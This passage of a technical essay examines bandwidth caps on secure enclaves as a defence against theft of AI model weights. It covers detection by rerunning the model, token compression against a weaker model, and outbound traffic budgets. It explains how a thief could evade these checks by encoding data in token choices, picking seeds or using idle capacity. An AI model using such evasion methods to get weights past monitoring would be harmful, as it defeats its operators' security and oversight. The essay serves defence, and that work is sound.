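A company that serves many customers may keep the same weights in ten enclaves. An intruder in all ten can take a different tenth of the weights from each and combine the pieces outside. If each enclave has a 1 Mbit/s link, the theft takes as long as it would over a single 10 Mbit/s link in the table, which is 111 days for the full copy, seven days for a copy 16 times smaller and 27 hours for one 100 times smaller.

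The thief's chance of success depends on how the company watches the enclaves. If one team with one set of tools monitors all ten, and either notices the intruder or doesn't, the chances are the same as for a single 10 Mbit/s link: 33%, 93% and 99%. But suppose each enclave has its own defenders with a separate 1% chance per day, and an alarm in any of them shuts all ten links. The thief then needs a tenth of the time but faces ten chances of discovery each day:

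chance of success = (1 − p)^(n × T)

T falls in proportion to n, so the two effects cancel and the chances return to 0.001%, 50% and 89%. Leaking in parallel would save time without making the theft safer for the thief. Real companies are probably closer to the first case, because their enclaves tend to run the same software, so a method that deceives the monitoring in one will often work in the others.

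If enough servers hold copies of the weights, even very slow links give little protection. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, by Roy Rinberg and colleagues, gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. At 1 Mbit/s each, they could send out all 12 TB in two hours and 40 minutes. Lucid Computing's 1 Gbit/s cap, which is meant to stop training, not theft, would let a single rack send out 6 TB of weights in about 13 hours.

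The company has to set one allowance for all copies of a model, including those in other companies' clouds, and divide it among the enclaves that hold them. With a total of 150 kbit/s and ten enclaves, each would get 15 kbit/s. With fewer enclaves, each could have a faster link, but many companies want several sites so that one failure doesn't stop the service.

Brown and colleagues also tested a watermark that could show afterwards which enclaves had leaked. It records a time and a place through small changes to the weights of one layer. The watermark survived further training on 1.2 million tokens, but they didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it.

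### Checking answers by running the model again

A thief who wants to avoid notice has to hide the weights in ordinary answers, and a company can limit how much hidden data fits there. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and software picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, question and seed can repeat the process and should get nearly the same answer.

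Rinberg and colleagues built a detector that checks answers by running the model again. One server logs every question, answer and seed, and a separate, isolated server reruns the model on a random sample of the logs. It can check all the tokens of an answer in one pass, so checking is typically three to ten times faster than generating the answer. Small rounding differences between runs mean that about 2% of the tokens could legitimately have come out differently, so the detector estimates how likely each token is to be legitimate and flags the unlikely ones.

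The thief can then choose only among tokens that the detector would accept. Where it would accept two tokens, choosing between them conveys one bit, and where it would accept only one, the thief can't send anything. Adding up these bits gives an upper limit on how much data any possible method could hide. For Qwen3-30B, the limit was less than 0.5% of the roughly 16 bits that a token could otherwise carry, or less than 0.08 bits per token. This slows the thief more than 200-fold.

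The paper's abstract gives a false-positive rate of 10⁻², or 1% of honest tokens, for this result, but the main text gives 10⁻² per cent, or 0.01%. If each answer were 500 tokens long, about one honest answer in twenty would contain a flagged token at the 0.01% rate, and nearly all would at 1%. Even at the lower rate, blocking every answer with a flagged token would block too many honest ones, so the company would have to look for accounts or servers that collect unusually many flags.

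The sample can be small. If 1% of the messages contain hidden data, checking 460 random messages gives a 99% chance of including at least one. But this works only if the thief can't predict the sample, alter the logs, take over the checking server or choose the seeds. A thief who can try many seeds and keep the answers that happen to encode the right bits can send data in text that passes every check.

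Suppose all of this works and the company has a 100 Mbit/s link. A thief who stays below the detector's limit gets 0.5 Mbit/s. At that rate, sending the full 12 TB would take six years, a copy compressed 16-fold 139 days, and a copy compressed 100-fold 22 days. A thief who doesn't mind being caught could use the whole 100 Mbit/s and send the 16-fold compressed copy in 17 hours.

Checking the answers therefore means the cap only has to slow an obvious theft until the defenders can react, instead of slowing a hidden one for as long as the weights are valuable. If the defenders need three days to notice, decide and cut the link, a cap of 23 Mbit/s is low enough for the 750 GB copy and 3.7 Mbit/s for the 120 GB copy. Both caps are far less restrictive than 150 kbit/s, but safety now depends on the checking system as well as the link.

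The remaining 0.5% comes from rounding differences, most of which aren't random, as Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. With the same type of chip, the same software and the same number of requests processed together, repeated runs matched to the last bit, except when certain routines for compressed weights added numbers in an unpredictable order. If a company also recorded the number of requests in the batch at each step, the check would become pass or fail. Cankaya also reproduced a small model's calculations exactly on an ordinary processor, so the checker doesn't need the same chips.

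*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, presented at a machine-learning conference in 2026, applies the same principle to agreements between rivals. The better an approved computation predicts the output, the less data can be hidden in it. With exact checking, a thief would have to rely mainly on timing and similar signals. Researchers have estimated a rate of about 100 bits per second for a well-built gateway, at which even the 750 GB copy would take 1,900 years.

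Nobody has yet shown that this works for the largest commercial services. Rinberg and colleagues tested models of up to 30 billion weights. When they sent the same question with the same seed to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times, the answers branched at about 5% of the points, compared with 0.2% for a small model on their own machines. A thief might also find questions for which many different tokens are acceptable, and Rinberg and colleagues leave open how much that would raise the limit.

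### What part of a copy is worth

The formula for the chance of success treats theft as all or nothing. Brown and colleagues assume that part of a model is worth far less than the whole. This is probably right for a plain copy that somebody interrupts halfway, because the thief would have to replace the missing layers, and training them again could cost a great deal.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long et al.) describes a system that changes a model's weights every 30 seconds without changing its answers, so pieces stolen at different times don't fit together. Joining them by further training took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train the model from scratch, and the changes slowed the model's answers by only 3%. But Brown and colleagues examined a similar defence and concluded that it isn't enough by itself, because a thief can undo much of the change. They repaired a single layer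 with little compute, although relearning the whole model at once was much harder.

Modern large models are often mixture-of-experts models, whose structure makes partial copies more useful. Most of their weights belong to many separate groups called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. Chen and colleagues found that, when space is short, dropping some experts works better than keeping all of them in very poor quality. At an average of 2 bits per weight, the model scored 74.5 with some experts dropped and 68.5 with all of them kept. It made little difference whether the method could drop up to 10% or up to 30% of the experts in each layer. Chen and colleagues had access to the whole model when they chose which experts to drop, but a thief inside the enclave could have that access too.

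Defenders can't count on the last part of the transfer being essential. If they stop a theft on day 69 of 1,111, the thief may already have a complete copy compressed 16-fold, because that copy is 750 GB, the same size as 6% of the full model. For choosing a cap, T should be the time needed to steal the smallest copy that could do serious harm, which may be much shorter than the time needed to steal a good one.

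## How much outbound traffic legitimate use needs

For a 12 TB model, the caps calculated so far range from about 15 kbit/s, for a company that might not notice a theft for years, to about 23 Mbit/s, for one that can detect a theft and cut the link within three days. A company can adopt a cap only if its ordinary outbound traffic fits under it. Brown and colleagues advise limiting outbound traffic to the minimum that legitimate users need. To find that minimum, the company has to list everything that leaves the enclave.

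The table is a sample budget. The text, embedding, image and training rows use published estimates and measurements. The other rows use round numbers for illustration.

| What leaves | Assumption | Average rate | Data out per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text, bare tokens | One 72-chip rack, 720,000 tokens per second, 2 bytes each | 11.5 Mbit/s | 124 GB |
| Text, packaged for streaming | The same tokens, 200 bytes each | 1.15 Gbit/s | 12.4 TB |
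| Embeddings | One rack at full capacity | 80 Mbit/s | 864 GB |
| Images | One 1.4 MB image every two seconds | 5.6 Mbit/s | 60 GB |
| Speech | 100 conversations at 32 kbit/s | 3.2 Mbit/s | 35 GB |
| Video | One high-definition stream at 5 Mbit/s | 5 Mbit/s | 54 GB |
| Server logs | 18 servers, 100 lines per second, 200 bytes a line | 2.9 Mbit/s | 31 GB |
| Hardware readings | 72 chips, 100 readings each every 15 seconds | 38 kbit/s | 0.4 GB |
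| Remote administration | Ten text terminals, one full screen per second each | 154 kbit/s | 1.7 GB |
| Raw research data | One layer's activity for a million tokens a day | 3 Mbit/s | 33 GB |
| Checkpoints | One 48 TB checkpoint a day | 4.4 Gbit/s | 48 TB |
| Synchronization between sites | 1.34 TB every ten seconds | 1.07 Tbit/s | 11,600 TB |

### Text from one rack

The amount of text that leaves a rack depends on how fast its chips produce tokens. Sarbakysh and Moskvin take 10,000 tokens per second per chip as an upper estimate, from the research firm SemiAnalysis's measurements of DeepSeek-R1, an open model with 671 billion weights. For a rack of 72 chips:

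72 chips × 10,000 tokens per second × 2 bytes = 1.44 MB per second, or about 11.5 Mbit/s

Two bytes per token already assumes light compression. Models typically choose from about 200,000 tokens, so a token's ID takes about 18 bits, or just over two bytes. The same token as text averages about four bytes. Heavier compression can shrink text much further, according to *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026).

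Larger models produce tokens more slowly. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack running a model with 6 trillion weights can read all of them from memory about 90 times per second. Each pass adds one token to every answer in progress. With a thousand or more answers in progress, the rack produces about 100,000 tokens per second, or 1.6 Mbit/s at two bytes each. A larger model therefore helps the defender, because it has more weights to steal and each rack sends out less text. A rack running DeepSeek-R1 at full speed takes 11 days to produce as many bytes of text as the model's weights fill at 16 bits each. For the 6-trillion-weight model, it takes almost two years.

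But a company that serves the public needs many racks, and every rack adds outbound text while the size of the weights stays the same. With 1,000 racks, those two years shrink to about 17 hours.

The data sent with the text can take up much more bandwidth than the text itself. Chat services usually stream an answer token by token so that the user can start reading immediately. In OpenAI's format, each token is sent in a small message that repeats the answer's ID, the time, the model's name and several other fields. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this takes about 200 bytes per token, a hundred times the size of the token itself. At that rate the rack needs 1.15 Gbit/s, and a cluster of 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens per second needs 320 Gbit/s, compared with 3.2 Gbit/s for the bare tokens.

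None of this packaging has to cross the capped link. A gateway outside the enclave can receive the bare tokens, wrap each one in the standard message, encrypt it and send it to the customer over an ordinary fast connection. The gateway never holds the weights, but the company still has to protect it because it handles customers' answers in readable form. The enclave can save space by sending tokens in a fixed order, so that the gateway can match them to answers without a label on each.

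The enclave also has to avoid sending each token in its own packet. The smallest Ethernet packet takes up 84 bytes on the wire, including the required gap between packets, so 720,000 single-token packets per second would need 484 Mbit/s. If the enclave fills large packets with tokens from many answers, the overhead falls to a few per cent. Cankaya and colleagues recommend grouping at least ten tokens per message for a different reason, to stop an inspector from working out the text from its hashes. They expect users will hardly notice the grouping.

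AI agents that search the web or run code add little outbound traffic. In Lucid Computing's design, the model only writes a short request for a tool. A program outside the rack runs the tool and sends the results back in a new prompt, along with the whole conversation so far. The web pages and repeated context travel inward, so they don't count toward the outbound cap.

### Images, sound and video

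Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured several kinds of work on their two rented servers. They recorded traffic between the servers, not traffic to customers.

| Work | Traffic between the servers |
|---|---|
| Text answers | About 10 KB/s on average, with brief spikes |
| Images, 1024 × 1024 pixels, one request every two seconds | Bursts of about 700 KB/s |
| Five-second video clips, 480 × 832 pixels | Less than images, with long gaps between bursts |
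| Ordinary training of models with 8 billion and 3.7 billion weights | 2–3 GB/s |
| DiLoCo training of the 8-billion-weight model, synchronizing every 500 steps | Almost nothing, then spikes of 150–200 MB/s |

At one request every two seconds, 700 KB/s is about 1.4 MB per image, enough to hold about 700,000 tokens, or more than 500,000 words. If a rack of 72 chips made images at the same pace per chip as the test servers, it would need at least 100 Mbit/s, about nine times the upper estimate for text. Newer chips would make images faster and need more bandwidth.

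Video needed less bandwidth than images in this test because each clip takes so much computing to make. The files are not small, so a faster video model would need more. Speech needs only around 32 kbit/s for good quality, but that is still far more than text. A minute of speech at 150 words is about 200 tokens, which would fit in 400 bytes as text, while the audio takes 240 KB, or 600 times as much.

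Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a passage, which search systems use to find related documents. A list of 1,536 numbers at four bytes each takes 6 KB, often more than the passage itself. Lucid Computing estimates that a rack returning mostly embeddings would send about 10 MB per second, compared with 1–2 MB per second for text with some allowance for packaging. Its 1 Gbit/s cap is higher because questions containing images could bring in 30–60 MB per second, and it wanted at least twice that as headroom. A company worried about weight theft could keep the inbound link fast and cap outbound traffic at a tenth of the inbound speed or less.

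These tests used four chips and small models, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin warn that traffic at a leading AI company could be heavier. For sizing a cap, the figures per image and per clip are probably more useful than the totals.

### Logs, administration and research

Servers constantly record data about their own activity, and much of it normally goes to a central system elsewhere. In the sample budget, a rack's 18 servers write 31 GB of logs a day, a quarter of the upper estimate for the rack's text. Temperatures, power readings and error counts take up far less space.

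Any of these records can also hide stolen data. An inspector can check a model's answer by rerunning the model, but can't check a reading such as fan speed this way. Cankaya and colleagues therefore handle timestamps, temperatures and similar readings with rules on how much of this data may leave. An enclave could keep detailed logs on its own storage and send out only alerts and daily totals, but an intruder who has taken over the enclave may be able to alter logs that never leave it. Sending out the few records that matter most for an investigation, such as logins and software changes, would use a small part of the budget.

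Remote administration fits easily under a cap of about 150 kbit/s, which RAND's suggestion gives for a 12 TB model, if staff use text. A terminal screen of 80 columns by 24 rows holds 1,920 characters, so ten administrators who each refresh a full screen every second need 154 kbit/s. That would fill the link, but in practice most of them would be reading rather than refreshing. A remote desktop that streams video of the screen can need several megabits per second for each person.

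Research results range from kilobytes to terabytes. A table of test scores takes a few kilobytes, and the complete answers to 1,000 questions at 10,000 tokens each take 20 MB. But researchers who study a model's inner workings often want the numbers that pass between its layers. If each layer passes on 16,384 two-byte numbers per token, one layer produces 33 GB per million tokens, and 100 layers produce 3.3 TB. Thiergart and colleagues keep this research inside the enclave, so only the findings have to cross the capped link.

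### What a large provider sends out in a day

In February 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was generating about 100 billion words a day. That is about 133 billion tokens, or 270 GB at two bytes each. A rough estimate circulating by early 2026 put OpenAI's output at about 1 TB of text a day, about the size of one frontier model at the time.

Traffic has grown a good deal since then. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, lists how many tokens per minute Google's own models process for customers through its APIs, and Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) gives the same figure for that quarter, about 22 billion. These totals include both the tokens that models read and the tokens they write. The last two columns assume that a tenth of the tokens are written, which is a guess, and that each token takes two bytes.

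| Quarter | Tokens per minute | Text out per day | Average rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 7 billion | 2.0 TB | 187 Mbit/s |
| Q4 2025 | over 10 billion | 2.9 TB | 267 Mbit/s |
| Q1 2026 | 16 billion | 4.6 TB | 427 Mbit/s |
| Q2 2026 | 22 billion | 6.3 TB | 587 Mbit/s |
| Q3 2026 | nearly 32 billion | 9.2 TB | 853 Mbit/s |

If only a twentieth of the tokens are output, the last two columns halve. Some output is also reasoning that customers never see and could stay in the enclave. But the figures leave out the Gemini app, which passed a billion monthly users in the third quarter of 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent company, doesn't publish daily use, so outsiders can't calculate how much text the app sends.

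At 9.2 TB a day, Google's interfaces would send out the equivalent of a 12 TB model in about 31 hours. That rate, 853 Mbit/s, is more than 5,000 times the 150 kbit/s cap that follows from RAND's suggestion. But it covers many models, and a company needs to compare the text from one model with the weights of that model. Companies often give their small models to the most people. According to Rijo, free Gemini accounts have had only the Flash-Lite model since October 9, 2026, and consumers have to pay to use the stronger Gemini 4 Argon. Google first released Gemini 4 Carbon, which it called its strongest, only to a group of trusted cyber defenders. A model with a few thousand users may be the one most worth stealing, and it may also send out so little text that a slow link is enough.

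### Links sized for the busiest hour

A company can't set its cap at its average traffic, because people don't ask questions at an even rate. Suppose an enclave sends 30 Mbit/s during the four busiest hours of the day and 6 Mbit/s during the other twenty. The average is 10 Mbit/s, but the link has to carry 30 Mbit/s to avoid delays. That link can send 324 GB a day, and customers use 108 GB, so two thirds of its capacity goes unused.

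A thief who used all the idle capacity could send out 216 GB a day without delaying any customer's answer, enough to take a 750 GB compressed copy of the weights in three and a half days. The link would run at full speed all night, which even simple monitoring should catch. A thief who used a tenth of the idle capacity would need 35 days, but the extra traffic might look like a month of higher customer demand.

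The company can shrink the idle share by making some traffic wait. AI companies already sell cheaper batch processing, which promises results within a day instead of seconds. If half of the peak traffic in the example can wait, a 15 Mbit/s link is enough. During the four busy hours, the link sends the urgent half immediately while the rest builds up to a backlog of 27 GB, which then clears in under seven hours. Only a third of this link's capacity is idle, and a thief who used all of that idle capacity would need two weeks for the same copy.

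Planning for growth also leaves capacity idle. Google's traffic rose 40% in three months, and at that rate a link with three times the capacity needed today would be full in about ten months. Because a hardware cap is slow to replace, a company will be tempted to install a much faster link than it currently needs, and thieves could use the spare capacity from the first day.

A company can also make the link's idle capacity harder for a thief to use. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends a "one-in-one-out" rule, under which every outgoing message must match an incoming request. A thief inside the servers then needs accomplices or fake customers outside to send requests, which is why the paper pairs the rule with identity checks on customers. A device outside the enclave should do the matching, because an intruder in the servers can't switch it off there.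 The rule doesn't limit the length of answers, so the company would have to do that separately.

### An enclave for researchers and an enclave for the public

An enclave that serves only a company's own staff needs much less outbound traffic, at least for now. Sam Altman said OpenAI's heaviest user consumes 100 billion tokens a month (Sunil, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s top user consumes 100 billion tokens a month*), and TechNews describes that user as someone inside the company (2026, *奧特曼曝 OpenAI 內部 token 用量冠軍，每月消耗 1,000 億 token*). If a tenth of those tokens are output, this person needs an average of 62 kbit/s.

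The table covers a company whose 1,000 researchers each use a hundredth as much, and a public service that sends ten pages of text a day (Brown and colleagues' assumption, about 30 KB) to each of 100 million people. Each link can carry three times its average traffic, and the last two columns assume that a thief uses the whole link to copy a 12 TB model.

| Enclave | Average rate | Link | Full copy, 12 TB | Compressed copy, 750 GB |
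|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 researchers | 0.6 Mbit/s | 1.9 Mbit/s | 600 days | 37 days |
| 100 million customers | 278 Mbit/s | 833 Mbit/s | 32 hours | 2 hours |

The researchers' company can also have its staff put up with a slow link, queue large jobs overnight and justify unusual transfers. A public service that did this would lose customers to its competitors. The company knows all its users by name, whereas a thief can open accounts with a public service.

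Automated research could remove much of this advantage. A company's outbound text would then depend far more on how many agents it runs than on how many people it employs. If all 1,000 researchers used as many tokens as Altman's top user, the average would rise to 62 Mbit/s. Some of the agents' output could stay in the enclave, but their code would need to leave because the SL5 draft keeps experiments outside. Code is compact, though, and a million lines at 40 bytes each would take about three minutes to send over the 1.9 Mbit/s link.

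### What cannot fit

With some care, a cap can accommodate text and many other outputs, but not anything as large as the weights. The clearest example is a checkpoint, a snapshot that a company saves during training so that it can resume after a failure. Lucid Computing estimates that training takes 8 to 16 bytes of memory per weight, because the chips also store running averages and other working data. For a model with 6 trillion weights, that is 48 to 96 TB, though a snapshot can leave some of it out. Sending 48 TB over a 10 Mbit/s link would take well over a year, and companies may save several checkpoints a day.

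Checkpoints therefore have to stay on storage inside the enclave. An off-site backup of the finished model can't go over the link either, because a link fast enough to send it overnight would also let a thief take the model overnight. Any copy that has to leave would go by encrypted drive, as the SL5 draft requires. Four 28 TB hard drives, which Cankaya and colleagues price at about €500 each, would hold even the 96 TB version. A company that runs the model in several enclaves has less need for a separate backup because each enclave holds a copy, but someone has to carry the weights to each one after training.

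Training a model across sites is harder to fit under a cap. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different text, and after each step they combine their proposed changes to the weights, called gradients. For DeepSeek-R1, Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that each exchange moves 1.34 TB in each direction, and they consider ten seconds a reasonable length for a step. That is about 134 GB per second each way, roughly 100,000 times the 1.44 MB of text the rack produces per second. Over an 11.5 Mbit/s link, a single exchange would take 11 days.

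In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, DiLoCo, which combines results only occasionally, reduced the total data exchanged between sites from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. But the test model's 8 billion weights fill only 16 GB at 16 bits each, so the sites still exchanged about six times the size of the model. A link that can carry that much traffic can also carry a stolen copy of the weights. Even if researchers could compress each exchange 100-fold, a 12 TB model synchronizing once a day would need about 11 Mbit/s, which is enough to send out a 750 GB copy in under a week.

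Thiergart and colleagues suggest delivering drives daily, which would avoid the link altogether. But at ten seconds per step, a site would take 8,640 steps between deliveries, far more than the 500 in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, and the sites' versions of the model drift further apart the longer they work separately. Copying is also slow. One hard drive writing 250 MB per second takes 13 hours to record 12 TB, so each site would do better with many fast drives working in parallel.

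Thiergart and colleagues were considering reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. It suits slow links better because most of the computing goes into the attempts, which are text. A site that produced 10 billion tokens of attempts a day could send them to a central enclave at an average of under 2 Mbit/s. Couriers would still have to carry the updated weights from the enclave to the other sites, so the attempts would always come from a version of the model that was about a day old. Nobody has published experiments at this scale that test whether the delay hurts the results much.

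A company might prefer to join its enclaves in two cities with a fast encrypted link and treat them as one. As long as the encryption held, an intruder who controlled the servers could then send weights only to a place that already had them. But anyone who broke or bypassed the encryption devices could send weights out thousands of times faster than over the capped link. The draft already calls for two encryption devices in series, from different suppliers, on the connections between facilities outside the enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues list as an open question whether even several such devices could protect a long-distance link against a state.

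## Reducing what has to cross the link

A company that can't raise its cap can serve more customers over the same link if each answer takes fewer bits. Two bytes per token is compact compared with the usual packaging, but much of a language model's output is predictable, and the enclave doesn't have to send what the receiver can predict.

### Compression against a weaker model

In his 2024 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt proposed running a second, weaker model on both sides of the capped link. It has to be a model whose theft would matter little, such as an open model or one of the company's own from a generation or two earlier. The strong model stays inside the enclave, and an answer goes out like this:

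1. A gateway outside the enclave receives a customer's question, gives it a short ID and sends both in.
2. The strong model writes its answer.
3. The weaker model inside the enclave reads the question and the answer so far, and calculates a probability for every possible next token.
4. A program called an arithmetic coder turns the token that the strong model chose into bits. It uses few bits if the weaker model expected that token and many if it didn't.
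5. The enclave sends the bits and the ID over the capped link.
6. The gateway runs the same weaker model on the same question, gets the same probabilities, and uses the bits to recover each token in turn.

The cost of a token depends only on the probability that the weaker model gave it:

cost in bits = −log2(probability)

A token with a probability of one half takes one bit to encode, and a token with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Suppose a customer asks why a program crashes, and the strong model answers "The bug is on line 47." The probabilities below are made up.

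| Token | Weaker model's probability | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The | 80% | 0.32 |
| bug | 50% | 1.00 |
| is | 95% | 0.07 |
| on | 70% | 0.51 |
| line | 99% | 0.01 |
| 47 | 2% | 5.64 |
| . | 60% | 0.74 |
| Total | | 8.3 |

At two bytes per token, the same sentence takes 112 bits. About two thirds of the compressed size is the line number, the only part the weaker model couldn't predict.

A token can take a hundredth of a bit because the coder encodes many tokens together as one number. It starts with all the numbers between 0 and 1 and gives each possible first token a stretch as wide as its probability, so "The" gets a stretch 0.8 wide. It then divides that stretch in the same way among the possible second tokens, and so on. After seven tokens the remaining stretch is about 0.003 wide, and the enclave sends a number inside it using nine or ten binary digits. The gateway makes the same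 divisions and checks which stretch the number falls in at each step to recover each token.

The enclave still has to group tokens from many answers in each packet, and a packet takes longer to fill when the tokens are compressed. Ten tokens from each of 1,000 answers, at one bit per token, come to about 1,250 bytes. At 90 tokens per second per answer, the customer waits an extra tenth of a second or so.

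### How small the answers get

Fabien Roger ran an early test for the appendix of Greenblatt's post, using Pythia, a family of open research models. He trained a large model to answer instructions, trained a smaller one to imitate its answers, and measured how well the smaller one predicted new answers. Encoding the answers with the smaller model's predictions would take less than one bit per token, and this number fell as both models got bigger with the size gap between them fixed. Greenblatt had hoped for 0.1 bits, but thought this unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write text that the weaker one can predict. Roger's large models always chose their most probable token, which makes text easier to predict than the random sampling that chat services often use.

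The difference between 1 bit and 0.1 bits per token matters a lot at scale. Greenblatt imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights that writes a short book for every person on earth, or 800 trillion tokens in total. The books would take up 100 TB at 1 bit per token, as much as the weights, but only 10 TB at 0.1 bits.

Roy Rinberg, Nicholas Carlini, Keri Warr and two co-authors ran larger tests for *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*. Their weaker model was Mistral-7B, an open model with 7 billion weights, and much of their text came from a public collection of a million real chatbot conversations. They sorted the conversations by topic and trained a small add-on to Mistral, called an adapter, for each of ten topics. Using the adapter that matched a conversation's topic halved the compressed size, from 18% of the original to 9%. Compressed sizes ranged from about 0.75 bits per token for role-play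 to 1.6 for creative writing.

Both sides of the link have to use the same adapter, so a program picks one based on the customer's question, which both sides already have. The program picked the right topic only 55% of the time, but the compressed size rose to just 10%, because the wrong adapters also improve compression.

The table applies these results to the upper estimate for one rack, 720,000 tokens per second.

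| Text | Bits per token | One rack |
|---|---|---|
| No further compression | 16 | 11.5 Mbit/s |
| Chat answers, Mistral-7B alone | 2.7 | 1.9 Mbit/s |
| Chat answers, adapter chosen from the question | 1.4 | 1.0 Mbit/s |
| Claude Opus's solutions to contest maths problems, Mistral-7B alone | 1.1 | 790 kbit/s |
| Planning figure | 1 | 720 kbit/s |
| The same maths solutions, rewritten briefly | 0.6 | 420 kbit/s |

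One bit per token is a reasonable planning figure for text that AI models write, though slightly low for general chat. Wikipedia articles, which contain more names, dates and other facts, took about 2.2 bits per token even with adapters.

For the last row, the researchers asked Opus to rewrite each solution as briefly as possible while keeping enough to infer the answer. The rewrites were about a quarter as long. Their words were harder to predict because the rewriting had removed stock phrases, but the total compressed size still fell by almost half. The customer loses the fuller explanation. The researchers checked that the answers stayed correct, but not whether people found the short versions as clear or useful.

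A thief using the whole link would need 96 days at 720 kbit/s to take a 750 GB compressed copy of a 12 TB model, compared with six days at 11.5 Mbit/s. A rack running a model with 6 trillion weights produces about 100,000 tokens per second. At one bit per token, its text would need about 100 kbit/s, which is under the 150 kbit/s cap that RAND's suggestion gives for such a model.

Compression alone isn't enough to protect the weights of a large public service. With 100 million customers, it would reduce the link's required capacity from 833 Mbit/s to about 26 Mbit/s, and the time to take the 750 GB copy of the weights would rise from two hours to under three days. That may be long enough for defenders who are watching closely, but a cap that has to work without them would need to be far lower.

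Compression also does not slow a thief who hides data in the choice of words, because it leaves the number of tokens unchanged. With Rinberg and colleagues' checks on the answers, such a thief could hide up to 0.08 bits in each token. For this rack that is up to 58 kbit/s, at which the 750 GB copy would take more than three years.

### What the compressor costs

The gateway can recover the text only if its probabilities match the enclave's exactly. One wrong token changes the weaker model's predictions for everything after it, so the rest of the answer turns into nonsense. The rounding differences that complicate checking answers are a problem here too, because the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In the 16-bit format that many models use, 2048 + 1 − 2048 comes to 0 if the chip adds from left to right, because the format can't represent 2049, and to 1 if the chip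 computes 1 − 2048 first.

Adler and Tang (2026), in *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression*, compressed Wikipedia articles and part of a Jane Austen novel on one Apple laptop and tried to recover them on a newer one. Ordinary arithmetic coding recovered none of the files correctly. Their own method rounds the probabilities to coarse steps and adds helper bits to settle cases near the edge of a step. At its most tolerant setting, it recovered every file correctly, but the compressed text was about three times as large. At three bits per token instead of one, the rack would need 2.2 Mbit/s. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* reports a smaller penalty for the same method on other texts, with output about 1.6 times the theoretical minimum. Hu and Tang (2026), in *A Model-Driven Lossless Compression Algorithm Resistant to Mismatch*, propose another method that tolerates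 mismatched probabilities.

An AI company can avoid mismatched predictions more easily than someone sending files between strangers' laptops, because it owns the machines on both sides and can make them identical. Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*, rewrote the chip's summation routines to always add numbers in the same order, and got identical predictions when compressing and decompressing on the same type of chip. The company would still have to update both sides at the same moment. To catch any remaining errors, the gateway could send each decompressed answer back over the fast inbound link, and the enclave could compare it with the original and resend any that differed.

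The compressor needs a lot of computing power. In *High-Throughput LLM-Based Compression and What It Takes* (Adams, Neubauer and colleagues, 2026), the fastest run compressed 181 KB of text per second on one Nvidia A100 chip, using a model with only half a billion weights. A rack's 720,000 tokens per second are about 2.9 MB of text, which would take about 16 such chips to compress at that speed.

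Decompression is slower because the gateway must recover each token before it can predict the next. Yan and colleagues measured 14.3 KB per second for existing software on a newer chip, the H100, and made it two to three times faster. Even at the faster speed, decompressing one rack's answers would take 70 to 90 H100s at the gateway, about as many chips as the rack has. These are research programs that handle 256 streams of text at a time. A company's own software could probably do much better with thousands of answers in progress, but the gateway would still need its own AI chips.

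The compressor runs inside the enclave, so its weaker model, adapters and coder would all have to pass the testing and signing that Thiergart and colleagues require there, and pass again whenever the company retrained them to match a new strong model. The cap doesn't depend on the compressor, though, because the slow link comes after it. An intruder who took over the compressor would get no more bandwidth.

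The compressor makes monitoring harder. Almost any string of bits decompresses into fairly fluent text, because the coder gives most of the number line to tokens to which the weaker model assigns high probability. Stolen data sent in place of an answer wouldn't look like gibberish at the gateway, so the company would have to rely on customer complaints or rerun the strong model to check its answers.

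The weaker model can also become worth stealing. The more closely it imitates the strong model, the less data has to cross the link for each answer, but the company then keeps a partial copy of the strong model's abilities outside the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues count a protected model's outputs among the assets to guard, because a rival could train on them.

### When the text is harder to predict

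Yan and colleagues point out that a bad prediction makes the compressed text longer but never wrong. So if customers' requests change and predictions get worse, responses may queue to cross the link. In the tests with Mistral-7B, programming answers compressed to 10% of their original size with the right adapter and 20% with an adapter for another topic. Random passwords and encrypted files hardly compress at all.

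Suppose the company installs a 1 Mbit/s link for the rack that normally needs 720 kbit/s, but 5% of the tokens begin taking 16 bits each instead of one. The average rises to 1.75 bits per token, and the rack produces 1.26 Mbit/s. After an hour, new answers wait 16 minutes to leave, and the backlog takes most of another hour to clear once traffic returns to normal. A hostile customer could cause this by asking for long lists of random numbers.

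Staff can't temporarily raise a hardware cap when demand is high, so the company has to manage demand, for example by charging customers per bit, limiting how many bits each can use, or running hard-to-compress jobs last.

### Sending only yes or no

The most extreme proposal in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* sends no text at all. A small model outside the enclave writes the answer, and the strong model only corrects it, in the manner of the game Twenty Questions. The researchers used two of Anthropic's models, Claude Haiku 4.5 as the small one and Claude Opus 4.5 as the strong one:

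1. Haiku attempts the problem.
2. Haiku writes ten yes-or-no questions about its own solution, such as whether it has read a phrase in the problem correctly.
3. Opus answers each question with one bit.
4. Haiku revises its solution.

The questions don't use the outbound allowance. The enclave can run its own copy of Haiku on the same problem to get the same questions, or the gateway can send them in over the fast inbound link, which is safer if the two copies might differ. Only ten bits leave the enclave. An Opus solution to a problem from AIME, an American mathematics contest, averages 1,083 tokens, so sending it would take about a hundred times as many bits, even at one bit per token.

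The researchers counted how often Opus's answers to Haiku's questions fixed problems that Opus had solved and Haiku had got wrong. As a control, Haiku answered its own questions, so Opus sent nothing.

| Test | Problems | Fixed with Opus's answers | Fixed with Haiku's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
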